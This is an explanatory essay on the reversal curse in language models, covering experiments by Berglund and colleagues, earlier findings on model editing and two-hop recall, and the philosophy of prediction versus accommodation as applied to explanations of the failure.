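# Explanations of the reversal curse, and whether they predicted other failures of knowledge retrieval in language models

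## The failure to be explained, and what would count as having predicted others

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can often name the work when asked who Daphne Barrington is. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it almost never names her, and it gives her name no higher probability than a random name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and invented Barrington for their experiments. A question that follows the order of the training sentence is a forward query, and one that reverses that order is a reverse query.

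Berglund and colleagues left the cause mostly to later work, and researchers have since proposed several explanations. Training on A before B may strengthen only the association from A to B. The fact may be stored in a form that only some questions can retrieve, or the training objective may never have trained the model on the reverse. Other proposals are that the weights are asymmetric, or that the model does not treat a name it reads and the same name it has to produce as one thing. Any explanation should at least fit the reversal curse. Models also struggle with questions that combine two stored facts, and with simple operations such as comparing two stored dates. A harder test is whether an explanation gives a reason to expect those failures too, and whether it gave that reason before anyone had observed them.

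### How a model learns a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token a is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all tokens b, where z_a is the logit of token a. Training compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the text. Most major models still learn this way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the task as a series of classification problems, each with a longer context than the one before.

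Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the loss is the sum over all tokens of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gives a token based on the tokens before it. A token adds 4.6 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and 0.7 if the probability was 0.5.

If whole words are treated as tokens, the loss for the Barrington sentence has one term for each word, given the words before it. For example, there is a term for "Barrington" given "Daphne", and one for "director" given "Daphne Barrington is the". "Daphne" comes first, so its term depends on no earlier words, and no term measures the probability of "Daphne" given the title. A model could therefore minimize the loss on this sentence and still be unable to answer who directed "A Journey Through Time".

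The loss has no term for the reversed question, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because training also changes a model's answers to prompts it was not trained on. A gradient update, the basic step of learning, calculates which direction of change in each weight (each adjustable number in the network) would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. On a single prediction, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) sets out, this raises the probability of the token that actually came next, and the other tokens lose probability because the total has to stay at one. The same weights serve every prompt, so an update on one sentence also shifts the answers to other questions, sometimes for the better. Berglund and colleagues trained their models on thirty paraphrases of each fact, all in one order, and found that the models could handle held-out wordings in that order. The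 loss had no term for those wordings either, so a full explanation has to account for why learning carries over to a new phrasing but not to the reverse order.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which stack two alternating kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each has several heads, which can follow different aspects of the text (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Following earlier research, Berglund and colleagues suppose that training uses the feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack to attach information about B to the model's representation of A. When the model processes a forward query, those layers can add the information they store about "Daphne Barrington", and attention can carry it to the end of the question, where the last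 layer turns it into logits.

Researchers often add test facts to a trained model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. Invented facts are useful here because the experimenter knows every sentence in which they occur. A fact about a real person may have appeared on the web in both orders, in which case a correct answer to a reverse query is weak evidence that the model can reverse a fact.

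Fine-tuning puts a fact into a model's weights, but a model can also use facts in its context, the text it is currently processing. The reversal curse concerns only knowledge in the weights. If the prompt contains the Barrington sentence, a model such as GPT-4 easily answers the reverse query, because attention can find the title in the text and pick up the name beside it. This rules out the explanation that models cannot recognize that "A is B" and "B is A" state the same identity, since they apply that rule well enough when the fact is in the prompt.

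### The neighbouring failures

Suppose the training set also contains, in a separate document, the sentence "'A Journey Through Time' had its premiere in Lisbon". The question "In which city did the work that Daphne Barrington directed have its premiere?" is then a two-hop question, because answering it requires two facts that the model learned separately. The question names only Barrington, so the model has to get from Barrington to the title and from the title to Lisbon. The title is the bridge entity that links the two facts.

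Both steps of the two-hop question run forward, so a model that can supply each fact separately but still gets the question wrong is not failing at reversal as such. An explanation based only on direction gives no reason to expect this failure. If the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought), then once it has written the title, the title is in its context and only an ordinary forward query remains. Comparing answers with and without chain of thought can therefore help to distinguish a missing fact from an inability to join two facts that are both present.

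Language models also have other kinds of trouble with single facts. Suppose a biography in the training set mentions Barrington's date of birth. Knowledge extraction is answering a direct question about that date when the model has seen it only in the biography's wording. Knowledge manipulation is performing a simple operation on the stored date: saying whether it falls before 1980 (classification), whether Barrington is older than another director (comparison), or which director has that birthday (search). Search is a reverse query, so an explanation of the reversal curse gets no extra credit for covering it, but classification and comparison are separate problems.

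### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a theory deserves more credit for results its author foresaw than for results its author already knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill answered that such coincidences impress only the ignorant. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design.

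Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos had used a simpler test, temporal novelty, which counts a prediction as novel if nobody knew the result when the theory appeared. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure, and on the usual account he had not used that figure to build the theory, though some historians dispute this. Under the temporal test this result does not count as a prediction, although most people consider it one of the theory's great successes. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that guided the hypothesis's construction. John Worrall expressed the idea as a rule against using a fact twice, "once in the construction of a theory and then again in its support" (quoted in Carrier's *On Novel Facts*). A result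 that meets this condition is use-novel, whether or not anyone already knew of it.

Use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on its author's biography, as Alan Musgrave objected in 1974, and that biography is often impossible to recover. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's theory of combustion, which historians have traced to an interest in effervescence, the burning of diamonds, the constitution of acids and the weight that metals gain when heated. The release of gas from heated metal compounds can support the theory if Lavoisier started from the weight gain, but not if he started from effervescence, because the release of gas would then have been part of his starting point. Machine-learning papers pose a milder form of the same problem, because the explanation and the experiments usually appear on the same day and a reader cannot see which came first.

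Worrall's later work offers a way around this problem, which is to ask whether one could have reached the theory without the fact. His example is the wave theory of light. The theory alone does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so one has to work it out from the bright and dark fringes the light makes behind two slits. Those fringes then support the claim about sodium only if there is some independent reason to believe in waves. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, points out that this version is incompatible with Worrall's earlier one, since it does not depend on how anyone actually arrived at the theory. That is an advantage for judging explanations of the reversal curse, because a reader can check the derivation for an assumption supported only by the result in question.

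For example, the claim that training strengthens only the route from A to B does not by itself predict that models will fail two-hop questions. That prediction also requires the assumption that models cannot connect two routes unless training has joined them. The assumption may be true, but if the only evidence for it is that models fail two-hop questions, then the failure was used to choose the assumption and does not support the original claim about direction.

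Peter Lipton argued that a successful prediction supports a theory more than a fit to known results does, because a scientist who already knows the result has a motive to fudge the theory to fit it, and may not notice that this makes the theory worse. When chemists found that some substances gain weight on burning, for example, defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released, proposed that it had negative weight. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) states this concern in statistical terms. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point on a graph, including the noise, and will then predict the next point badly. Success on data that were not used to fit the curve is evidence against such overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober hold that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is defective only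 where its methods fail to guard against overfitting.

The reply is that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters, not which came first. John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis proposed before the data usually has other grounds behind it, and on Keynes's view those grounds account for its extra credibility. Colin Howson added a case in which fitting a hypothesis to the data is plainly harmless. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, notes the share that are black, and proposes that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was based on them.

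The reply seems right about urns, but it has less force where nobody can inspect the logical relation directly. Hitchcock and Sober themselves allow that the history of two theories adds nothing if one can score both for fit and simplicity. A verbal explanation of why a network fails at something is hard to score this way, because there is no agreed way to count its adjustable parts. Douglas and Magnus argue in *State of the field* that successful prediction is useful to scientists because they never have perfect knowledge of their theories. Most philosophers who favour prediction now defend this weaker view, that successful prediction is a symptom of a good theory but adds no merit of its own. Working scientists are divided. In Schindler's survey, 54.7% of natural scientists and 36.4% of social scientists thought that correctly predicting new phenomena was better evidence for a theory than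 explaining old ones.

Accommodation has one advantage. Dellsén argues that nobody can have doctored data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Berglund and colleagues remark that a slight change of prompt could raise a model's score, so even without fraud, an experimenter who expects a failure can produce one by wording the prompt badly. A failure that somebody else published earlier is free of that suspicion, at least with respect to the later explanation.

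### Four questions

All this suggests four questions to put to each explanation of the reversal curse when someone credits it with a further failure.

1. Does the further failure follow from the explanation without new assumptions?
2. Did anyone already know of the failure when the explanation appeared?
3. Did the explanation's authors use the failure in building it?
4. Does the explanation rule out something that its rivals allow?

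The first question helps identify a loose use of the word "predict". Berglund and colleagues ask whether models also fail to reverse other relations, "as the Reversal Curse predicts", and give as one example the step from "The cup is on the table" to "The table is under the cup". This is a sensible test of whether an observed pattern extends to new cases, but the prediction doesn't depend on any proposed cause. If models do fail on cups and tables, the result would support every explanation of the reversal curse about equally.

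Dates settle the second question, whether the result already existed when the explanation was proposed. This question matters least of the four. A result that already existed can still support an explanation, as Mercury shows. If the result did not exist yet, the explanation cannot have been built around it, which also answers the third question. The third question can be hard to answer when the result did exist. Douglas and Magnus suggest presuming accommodation in doubtful cases, though accommodated evidence still counts for something.

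The fourth question comes from Musgrave, who proposed calling a consequence of a theory novel if the best rival theory does not also imply it. This question is the easiest to forget when all the available results are failures.

### How little a failure can be worth

A small calculation using the law of likelihood shows why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the law holds that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the first makes the evidence more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that support.

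The two hypotheses here are invented. The first is that a model correctly answers nine in ten of the queries it practiced in training and none of the others. The rival hypothesis is that a model, however it was trained, succeeds only one time in ten when it has to produce a rare name that is not in the prompt.

Suppose researchers try three untrained queries, each with a rare name as its answer or its bridge entity, and the model fails all three. Under the first account, this outcome was certain. Under the rival account, each failure had a probability of 0.9, so if the failures are independent, the probability of all three was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The result therefore favors the first account by 1 to 0.729, or about 1.37 to 1, and someone who started at even odds would now put that account at 58%. If a common cause makes the failures occur together under the rival account, the ratio can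 fall as low as 1.11 to 1.

Next the researchers train a fresh model on sentences that put the title before the name, and ask it for the name. The first account gives success a probability of 90%, the rival 10%. If the model succeeds, that single result favours the first account by 9 to 1, and takes someone from even odds to 90%. It would need twenty-one independent failures of the earlier kind to do as much. (The real experiments would have been hard on this rival. The models of Berglund and colleagues readily produced an invented person's name when the training sentences had put the description first.)

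On the first account, failure is certain, so a single success would have refuted it. But if the rival account were true, three tests would have produced at least one success only 27% of the time. Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it, so by her measure three failures are a mild test.

The figures are only an illustration. Classical statisticians in the tradition of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson reject the law of likelihood. Its strictest defenders apply it only to hypotheses that fix exact probabilities, and verbal explanations don't do that. But the imbalance remains with rougher numbers, because a result that everyone expected does little to show whose explanation is better.

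Reports of failure give little support to the view that a model will fail on any query it was not trained to answer, because models can miss such questions for many reasons, such as a rare name, a small network or a clumsy prompt. Taken literally, the view is false, since models do answer forward queries in wordings that did not appear in training. Its defenders therefore have to say which untrained questions a model will get right, and what change in the training text would turn a failure into a success. Tests of the account should check those predicted successes.

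## Before September 2023: signs that recall depended on direction and on the number of steps

When Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in September 2023, other researchers had been studying for several years how language models store facts. Some had already seen signs that recall depended on direction, on the number of steps, or on both.

### An early experiment in which reversal worked

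*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, June 2020) tested both reversal and two-step inference in BERT, a masked language model. BERT learns by predicting randomly hidden tokens in a sentence from the words on both sides. Kassner and colleagues trained it from scratch on artificial facts about 5,000 invented entities, so they knew exactly what it had seen.

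Each rule had its own set of training texts. For symmetry, the texts paired facts of the form "e r f" with "f r e", as in "Barack married Michelle" and "Michelle married Barack". For inversion, the second fact used a different relation ("John loves soccer", "soccer thrills John"). For composition, two facts together implied a third. For example, "leopards are faster than sheep" and "sheep are faster than snails" imply that leopards are faster than snails. The training texts included all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. The model then had to complete the other 10% without the premises in the prompt.

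BERT completed 98.40% of the held-out facts for symmetry, 87.21% for inversion, and 0.01% for composition. The composition result is no better than picking one of the 5,000 entities at random.

BERT succeeded on reversal by treating every relation as symmetric, and it also swapped the entities in facts whose relation followed no rule. When Kassner and colleagues added facts showing that the relations were not symmetric, precision on inversion fell to 17%, so the model had not learned which relations have an inverse. Still, BERT could not have swapped entities so freely without some way to retrieve the first entity from the second, which the models that Berglund and colleagues tested lacked.

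BERT's training may explain the difference. Masking the first entity in "e r f" trains the model to predict e given f, so a single sentence can train it in both directions. A model that reads from left to right is trained only to predict f given e from that sentence. Kassner and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of training, so their result is only weak evidence that the objective matters.

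They investigated the failure on composition further by sorting entities into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations. Precision then rose above 50%, peaking at 76%. This may not be two-hop recall, though. If a model has learned that nine members of a group are faster than snails, it can predict the same of the tenth without using the fact about sheep.

### Facts as entries in a one-way table

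Researchers studying left-to-right models instead asked where a network stores its facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a lookup table. For an input vector x, the layer computes a coefficient mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ) for each of its memory cells, where kᵢ is the cell's key, and then adds up the cells' values vᵢ, each multiplied by its coefficient. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key matches some pattern in the preceding text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. Such a table maps a pattern to what follows it, but not the reverse.

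Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, tried to find where in the model a particular fact is retrieved. Their method, causal tracing, first runs a prompt such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" through the model and records the internal state at every token and layer. It then runs the prompt again with noise added to the tokens of the name, so that the model no longer answers correctly. Finally, it repeats the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded state each time, to see which states bring back the answer "soccer".

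Across 1,000 facts, restoration helped most at the end of the prompt, as expected, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. When Meng and colleagues also froze the feed-forward layers at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the lower layers no longer helped. They inferred that these feed-forward layers supply what the model knows about the subject, and that attention carries it to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) refined this account. It found that the subject's position gathers many attributes at once, and that attention heads later pick out the one needed to answer the question.

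To check the idea, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact in one layer. For example, an edit might change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

1. They compute a key k* for the subject, by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over several texts.
2. They search for a value v* which, as the layer's output at that token, makes the model answer "Rome" without disturbing what it predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a".
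3. They change the layer's weight matrix W as little as possible, subject to the condition that k* now gives v*.

Edited versions of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. The models kept their old answers to about three quarters of the questions on neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre. But every rewording contained the subject and asked for the object, so the scores did not measure whether an edit also worked in reverse, from object to subject.

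### Why the edits did not run backwards

In a 2022 forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, Jacques Thibodeau reports editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then giving it a prompt that did not name the tower. The model wrote about the Colosseum, as if it had not been edited. The same thing happened across many examples every time Thibodeau swapped subject and object, although the post gives no scores. A prompt about Paris still brought up the Eiffel Tower, so the model placed the tower in either city depending on the prompt.

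The algebra of ROME makes this almost inevitable. Let C be the matrix that records how keys vary and overlap across ordinary text. Solving the third step of the method shows that, for any key k, the edit changes the layer's output by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The fraction is one when k = k*, so the output becomes v*, and it is close to zero when k overlaps little with k*, so the output hardly changes. A prompt that mentions only Rome produces keys for Rome, so the edit has little effect on it. Thibodeau noticed that an edit to where "cheese" comes from did not affect "fromage" but sometimes spread to "cheddar" and "gouda". This fits the formula if the model represents English names of cheeses by similar keys.

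So the one-way edits are weaker evidence about training than they seem. ROME writes to a single key by design, so the result would have been one-way even in a model that had learned every fact in both directions. The Paris prompt does suggest that GPT-2 stored "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower" in separate places, since changing one left the other intact. But the reversal curse also means that training on one order fails to store the other. An edit cannot show that, and GPT-2 had presumably read about the tower in both orders.

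Thibodeau then conjectured more generally that what people see as one fact "may be multiple facts for a transformer", and that bidirectional models might be different. The ROME paper, in the version published in the 2022 conference proceedings, lists among its limitations that edited associations are directional, so changing both directions takes two edits. An earlier draft of the passage doesn't mention this. Thibodeau had raised the point with Meng and colleagues, which may be why they added it.

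Systematic scores for reverse queries came later. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) first appeared in May 2023, and its later version includes a "reversed relation" test of whether an edit carries over. If the first version also had this test, researchers were scoring reverse queries on edited models a few months before the reversal curse was named. The curse was already known by October, when *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) focused on it in edited models and found that they did significantly worse on reverse queries than on forward ones.

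### Two steps

The evidence on two-hop questions was much more developed. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., October 2022) tested models in the GPT-3 family on about 8,600 two-hop questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Press and colleagues chose pairs of facts that are each common on the web but that hardly any page would combine, so that a model could not have memorized the answer.

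They also asked the two component questions separately. When the models got both components right, they still got about 40% of the two-hop questions wrong. This share, called the compositionality gap, did not shrink as the models grew, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations. Results varied widely by category. One GPT-3 model correctly answered about 85% of the questions about the internet domain of a person's birthplace, but only 1.2% of those about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born, even though it correctly answered about 80% of the component questions in that category.

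The gap counts only cases in which the model answered both component questions correctly, in the direction that the two-hop question needs. This rules out the most direct link to reversal, which is that the model failed because it lacked a reverse entry for one of the facts. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out the component questions and answers before the final answer, which also suggests that the model had trouble combining the facts rather than recalling them.

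The gap was also far from total, unlike the failure in BERT. This may be partly because the questions were about real celebrities. If a model's training data includes a lot of text about Kahlo, her name will appear there near "Mexico" and many other things Mexican, and the model may guess a calling code without first retrieving her country.

Two benchmarks in 2023 tested whether editing a fact in a model also changed the facts that depend on it. MQuAKE (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, May 2023) asks questions whose answers should change with the edited fact. For example, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. Models edited with the methods of the time recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on these questions. RippleEdits (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, July 2023) tested 5,000 edits for several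 kinds of consequence, including answers to two-hop questions and facts implied by the logic of a relation (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling). The editing methods again failed to change the model's knowledge consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

Thibodeau had already reported this failure in the same post as the one-way edits. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. ROME's algebra explains this about as well as it explains the failure in reverse. The edit is tied to the key for her name in a middle layer, and a prompt that mentions only the film may not produce that key there. By the end of 2022, then, one explanation covered both failures in edited models. But it concerned a method that edits a middle layer, whereas ordinary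 training can change every layer.

### Estimating what a sentence in reverse order teaches

The work that came closest to the reversal curse before it was named appeared in August 2023. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) investigated which training texts are responsible for a given answer. In principle, one could add a text to the training set, retrain the model and measure how the answer's probability changes. Doing this thousands of times would take too much computation, so they estimated the change.

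Take the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff", both invented, and let f be the log-probability of the completion. Adding one copy of a text z to a training set of N texts changes f by approximately

−(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here −∇L(z) is the direction in which a gradient update on z would push the weights. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push most where the loss curves most sharply, since moving the weights in those directions would most disrupt what the model has already learned. The product with ∇f then measures how far the resulting shift goes in the direction that makes "Zorald Pfaff" more probable. H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to use directly, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it layer by layer.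 This let them study models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only the weights of the feed-forward layers.

The researchers first noticed the effect in real text. For a query about the first president of the United States, the most influential passages nearly always had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name. They then wrote test sentences about an invented country, Astrobia. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last, but the influence dropped considerably when the name came first ("Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia"). The remaining influence did not change when they deleted everything about the presidency, so it came from the name alone. Sentences about an invented substance, gleem, gave the same result.

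Word order also mattered in translation. For a query that asked for an English passage in Mandarin, the most influential texts were mostly English passages followed by Mandarin ones. The paper reports that putting the Mandarin first cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the one example with printed figures, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, only a factor of four. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. If that score is the baseline, the influence that came from pairing the two languages fell from 0.096 to 0.010, a factor of 9.6.

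Grosse and colleagues also proposed a cause. A model's lower layers begin processing the words it has read, and its upper layers work out the details of the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" therefore updates how the lower layers represent him, while answering a question whose answer is "George Washington" depends on the upper layers. Unless the layers share weights, updating the lower layers does not directly update the upper ones.

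This is a proper explanation in the sense of the four questions because it rules something out. If it is right, a network that used the same weights in all its layers should suffer less from the reversal curse. It also has a consequence for two-hop questions, which they do not draw because they discuss only word order. In a two-hop question, the model arrives at the bridge entity as an output, in its upper layers, while the second fact starts from that entity as an input, in lower layers. Unless the second fact also has a copy further up, the model should have trouble using it without first writing out the bridge entity. Extending the explanation from reversal to two-hop failure therefore needs hardly any new assumption. The explanation came too late for this to count as a temporal prediction, but the argument does not rely on two-hop results, so the prediction has some claim to be use-novel.

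Grosse and colleagues stress that influence estimates describe only small changes around the final weights, so a model might still learn to generalize across word orders during training through larger changes that the method misses. They had not trained a model on the Astrobia sentence and asked it the question.

### Gary Marcus's claim to have foreseen it

When Berglund and colleagues published their paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, welcomed it and said the history went much further back. He wrote that his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* had given "principled reasons to anticipate such failures", and that he had obtained "a very closely-related result" in 1998.

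The 1998 result concerned a different task, in which Marcus trained small networks to copy their input. The training inputs were all even numbers in binary notation, which end in 0. Given an odd number, the networks typically produced a 0 in the last place, because they had never been trained to produce a 1 there. In another test, a network trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" could not complete "a blicket is a", where "blicket" was a new word. Both are failures to apply the identity function to unfamiliar items. Neither test involved a stored fact about two entities or a query in the opposite order.

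Marcus's general argument in the book can account for the reversal curse only with an added assumption. He held that networks without explicit variables cannot extrapolate beyond the space of their training examples, and a model that has seen only "A is B" has arguably not been trained in the part of that space where "B is A" lies. But the models of Berglund and colleagues could handle new wordings in the trained order, which were not in the training set either. One therefore has to assume that a paraphrase falls inside the training space and a reversed sentence outside it, and the main reason to draw the line there is the reversal curse itself. The argument would have fitted just as well if the models had failed on paraphrases too.

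Marcus also cites Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone able to think that John loves Mary must be able to think that Mary loves John. Their claim is about which thoughts a mind can have, not about inference, since the second thought does not follow from the first. Language models do fairly well by this standard, because they can represent either order and easily reverse a fact in the prompt.

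Marcus therefore deserves some credit for expecting this general kind of failure decades early, despite strong resistance. But the work he cites does not describe the specific contrast between forward and reverse queries.

### What was known by the end of August 2023

Before September 2023, the general conclusion that recall depends on direction existed only as a conjecture or an estimate. Thibodeau had guessed at it from edits that were bound to work in only one direction. Grosse and colleagues went furthest, with a general pattern, a mechanism, and a detail that Berglund and colleagues then found in direct tests: if a sentence in the wrong order teaches a model only that a name exists, the right name should be no more probable than any other name from the training set. It would be a stretch to call this a forecast, because the two groups worked at about the same time and Berglund and colleagues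 treat the influence results as contemporary evidence.

Papers reported two-hop failure in a masked model in June 2020 and in GPT-3 in October 2022. Explanations proposed after the reversal curse was named therefore could not have predicted this failure before it was reported, although it may be use-novel for some of them, meaning that it was not used to construct them. They could still forecast more specific results, such as which changes to the training text would make a model succeed on a two-hop question it used to fail.

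## September 2023: the first direct tests of reversal

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the reversal curse while studying whether a language model can act on facts that appeared only in its training data. In that project, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then named Pangolin in a prompt and checked whether the model replied in German. It did when the training set included 300 paraphrases of each description, but not when each had a single wording. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, so the model had to combine two training documents. Paraphrases helped there too, though less, so the group that discovered the reversal curse already had a partly successful two-hop result.

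That paper's reference list already includes a manuscript called "The curse of reversal", in preparation as of August 2023. Berglund, Tong and colleagues later posted the introduction to their reversal paper on the forum LessWrong, where one of them wrote that three concurrent projects, including theirs, had each discovered the effect in some form. The other two were the influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues and a study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues of how models learn from definitions of varying reliability.

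### Three experiments

The paper appeared on 21 September. For the first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, each description meant to fit exactly one person. Thirty facts always put the name first and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, and served only as training examples. With thirty paraphrases for each fact and order, this came to 3,600 short documents. The researchers then asked about the one-order facts in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer this often:

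| Order in training | Asked for the description, given the name | Asked for the name, given the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.

Testing for exact matches could miss a weak association, so the researchers also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name from the fine-tuning set after the correct name's description. Across three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the random name was on average somewhat more probable than the correct one. The choice of random names may explain this. If some came from facts that put the description first, the model had learned to produce those names after a description, which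 would bias the comparison slightly against the correct name.

The second experiment tested facts about real people. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. Because it might name a brother or sister of the celebrity first, they asked ten times and counted a success if any answer named the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the 1,573 pairs. It had already named the parent correctly in every pair, so the 33% is the share of facts it had given in one direction that it could also give in the other.

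This is only indirect evidence, since the researchers did not know what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. The third it got right may have appeared in that text with the parent first, and the failures could have other causes, such as training not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found that these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Their best-known example, that GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, was a poor choice because sources refer to his mother by several names, as a co-author conceded on LessWrong.

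The third experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for how to answer specific questions, some with the question first and some with the answer first, and then asked the questions. The models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question first, and less than 7% when it put the answer first. Over twenty passes through the data, the lower figure varied between 0 and 7% without improving. An instruction does not state that two things are identical, so the effect does not depend on the word "is".

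### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues tried to make the failure go away, mostly in variations on the first experiment:

- They tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on a small GPT-3 model, and more on a Llama-1 model.
- They tested models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.
- They included the thirty facts in both orders, so that the model could pick up the habit of reversing.
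- They increased the data to 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each, or 40,000 documents. The smallest GPT-3 then produced the right name 99.9% of the time in the trained order, and got every reverse query wrong.
- They wrote the training data as questions and answers instead of statements.
- They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains only a set of input vectors placed before the prompt.

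The prompt-tuning test used one fact and one Llama model, but it had a better baseline than the comparison with random names. It compared how well the model predicted the same ending after the right beginning and after a wrong one, which controlled for how probable the ending was in general. The two scores were nearly the same.

None of these remedies added the tested facts to the training data in reverse order. One author explained on LessWrong that this was deliberate, because the team was looking for a case where a model infers the reverse without being trained on it, not for a practical fix.

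The models could reliably reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. After three worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, reversed 100% of the name-first facts and 96.67% of the description-first ones, and the larger models reversed every fact.

### The "myopic" update

The paper only briefly sketches a cause. Training on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B. But the paper calls the update "myopic" because it depends on the model's prediction of B given A, and not on having to predict A from B in the future. This is the first form of the directional association account, which holds that training strengthens only the association from A to B. Grosse and colleagues had attributed the asymmetry to the network's layers,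 whereas this sketch attributes it to the training signal.

A formula makes clearer how much the sketch explains. Suppose a gradient update of size η raises log p(B | A). To a first approximation, the same update changes log p(A | B) by

η ∇log p(A | B) · ∇log p(B | A).

The product is positive if the two predictions push the weights in similar directions. For a new wording of the forward query, the corresponding product is usually positive, because the same name activates much the same parts of the network. The update is myopic in the sense that it follows only the gradient of the forward prediction, but it can still improve other predictions, as it does for paraphrases. The experiment found that the reverse query gets no such benefit, but the sketch does not derive this result.

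In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues allow for a "meta-learning" story in which a model does store A and B symmetrically. People often state a fact in both orders, sometimes within a paragraph, so a document that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A". A model that had learned this pattern could have become able to learn both orders from seeing just one. The experiments suggest that GPT-3 and Llama-1 had not done so, but myopic updates alone did not rule it out. In its current form, the myopic-update explanation is therefore consistent with the reversal curse but rules out very little.

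The myopia explanation also extends too easily to other failures. Updates on "A is B" and "B is C" don't depend on whether the model will later have to get from A to C, so one could argue that myopia predicts failure on two-hop questions. The same reasoning would predict failure on paraphrases, which the models handled, and on the two-hop chatbot task, where they partly succeeded.

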